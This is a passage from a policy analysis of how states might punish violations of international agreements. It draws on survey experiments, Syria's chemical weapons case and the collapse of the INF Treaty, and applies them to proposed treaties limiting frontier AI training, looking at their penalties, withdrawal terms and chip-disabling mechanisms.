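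The answers about economic measures are less encouraging for enforcement. Even when the foreign government was breaking the laws of war, the average answer in all three countries was above 4, so people leaned slightly towards aid rather than sanctions. A violator could expect mild condemnation and less help, which might matter a great deal to a poor government fighting rebels but much less to one that needs no foreign aid.

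Every participant read that each side had either followed or broken the law, so the experiment can't show whether people were rewarding obedience or punishing violations. The scenario also left out features that complicate a breach by an autonomous system, such as a denial or a possible malfunction. In a 2024 follow-up with 549 Americans, compliance raised approval of the foreign government more when American interests in the war were high (from 0.35 to 0.55) than when they were low (from 0.43 to 0.53).

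*The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* (2025) asked 1,502 Americans how their country should respond to uncooperative allies, such as ones that bought weapons from Russia or China or refused to send troops on a joint operation. Most supported some form of pressure, and they preferred economic sanctions and cuts in military aid to public criticism. They were markedly less willing to punish democracies, while a formal alliance treaty made no significant difference. The survey asked about uncooperative allies, not ones that had broken a law. But if the same reluctance applies to broken AI promises, Americans would be less willing to punish a democracy whose drone malfunctioned than an autocracy whose drone did the same.

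### Syria and the chemical weapons ban

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction but went on using chemical weapons. A joint UN team blamed the government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia ended the team's work with a veto that November. In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, gave the organisation the power to name culprits itself. Its investigators then concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017.

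In April 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation, a penalty they had never imposed on any country before. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 193 members supported even this modest penalty. Syria still had to obey the convention. Bashar al-Assad's government denied the accusations, and cooperation with the inspectors improved only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

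The suspension came four years after the attacks at Ltamenah. In the illustrative model, a four-year delay reduces *L* from 14.7 to about 9.7, so a violator would gain from a breach worth 10 even if punishment were certain. The United States retaliated much faster after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within days. Yet OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force used chlorine again at Saraqib and Douma in early 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria together after those attacks.

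Assad was fighting for his survival, so he probably valued any military advantage far more than a vote in The Hague. Russia also protected him in the Security Council, the only body that could have imposed UN sanctions. His case is weak evidence of how a government with less at stake and no such protector would respond. But the investigators had soil samples, witnesses and munition fragments, and nobody could blame a machine for choosing the targets. If other states took four years to agree on a small penalty with that evidence, they are unlikely to act faster when the main evidence is a drone's secret log.

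### How the INF Treaty ended

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile that broke the treaty. Russia denied it and later said the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres.

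Russia made its own accusations, saying that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles and that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that drones return to base and are therefore not missiles. Whatever the merits of Russia's argument, the negotiators of 1987 had not written their definition with armed drones in mind, which gave an accused state something to argue about thirty years later. The definitions in an AI agreement might become outdated in the same way within two or three years.

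In February 2019, with the support of its NATO allies, the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. This reciprocal response meant Russia no longer benefited from American restraint, but it also freed Russia to deploy its own banned missile openly. Reciprocity deters a violator only if it would rather keep the agreement than see both sides abandon it, and Russia may not have had that preference.

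The United States also had a motive besides punishing Russia. China had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range, so some American officials wanted to be free of the treaty anyway. When a state drops a promise after its rival cheats, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is enforcing the rule or taking an opportunity to escape it.

The aftermath supports Downs and Jones. In early 2021, less than two years after the INF Treaty collapsed over alleged Russian cheating, the United States extended New START with Russia for another five years. New START had its own inspections, so the United States didn't have to rely on Russia's word. This suggests that states may keep cooperating with a suspected cheat wherever they can check what it does, which protects useful agreements but also reduces the penalty for cheating.

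### What proposed AI treaties would do to violators

No treaty limits frontier AI, but researchers have drafted or outlined several. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly below what many recent models needed, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a similar limit, and focuses on how such an agreement should end.

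| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Main penalties | Extra monitoring, loss of AI hardware, sanctions, and sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Mainly damage to reputation; perhaps sanctions or referral to the Security Council |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice needed to leave | 12 months | 4 months |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
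| What a leaver must do | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | No surrender of hardware |

Under the Institute's draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, then decides whether there was a violation. The council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, though the other could still use its intelligence agencies. The draft also lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews these actions but doesn't have to authorise them in advance, so a member could find it easier to bomb a suspicious data centre than to have it inspected.

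Unlike other penalties, destroying or seizing the hardware removes the gain from the breach as well as punishing the violator. In the illustrative example, the expected penalty was about 8.4 and the gain 10. If the other side could also stop one project in six before it produced anything, the expected gain would fall to about 8.3, below the expected penalty, and cheating would no longer be worthwhile. This matters for superintelligence because losing a few years of trade would not deter a state that expected to dominate the world with it.

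Scher and colleagues support these measures with precedents such as the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked in their examples had nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that the sanctions the Security Council imposed after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test did not stop its programme. China and the United States are the two countries most able to break the agreement, but attacking either would be extremely dangerous, so the threat of force is credible mainly against other countries.

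The quality of the evidence matters more as the penalty becomes more severe. If other states strike when they are only 67% sure that a suspicious incident means cheating, about one strike in three would hit a country that had kept its word. The draft requires strikes to be necessary and proportionate and asks other members not to retaliate, but a wrongly accused government whose data centre had just been destroyed would probably retaliate anyway.

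Economic penalties are less dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes fining chipmakers that exceed their quotas, suspending their licences and cutting them off from essential machines and software. Governments could also restrict trade with a violator, and chips that need a regularly renewed licence would stop working if the licence lapsed. These threats are credible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. But most of those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so the penalty would hurt China far more than the United States. Beijing would have good reason to reject a treaty that relied on it.

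A state can also avoid penalties by leaving the agreement. If it can withdraw lawfully with few consequences, it has no need to cheat, and other states will find it harder to justify punishing it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended, and claimed in 2003 that only that one day of notice remained. Many states still don't recognise the withdrawal. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite analysts who think North Korea keeps a possible return as a bargaining chip, and take this as a sign that even broken agreements have some influence, but this is a generous interpretation given that North Korea now has dozens of warheads.

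Finke chose a four-month notice period because builders have completed a large data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would need to be able to leave before it overtook them. The period would be shorter than in about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Without such an outsider, Finke would allow no withdrawal, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships from 1922. The treaty is an odd precedent because any party could end it after 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan did.

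The five-year term also weakens deterrence because a violator has little cooperation left to lose near the end of the agreement. With one year remaining, the loss in the example is only 3.6, compared with 14.7 at the start. A good chance of renewal would raise the loss, but Finke recognises that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race.

The Institute's draft, at the opposite extreme, would make a state that left give up its large AI clusters, and the state would remain a possible target afterwards. A state that left would be treated almost as harshly as one that cheated, which would discourage easy exits but make it much harder to persuade a great power to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to give up hardware goes further than any earlier withdrawal clause they could readily find. They cite the sanctions on North Korea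 as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left, but those sanctions are much milder than the strikes their draft allows.

They also mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. Finke describes a milder version in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. The milder version works much better when the evidence is uncertain. A government that was only 67% sure of a violation could stop the suspect's chips for a week while inspectors looked, and restore them if it was wrong. But the government could also stop the chips during an unrelated crisis, and by then hospitals, banks and armies might depend on them.
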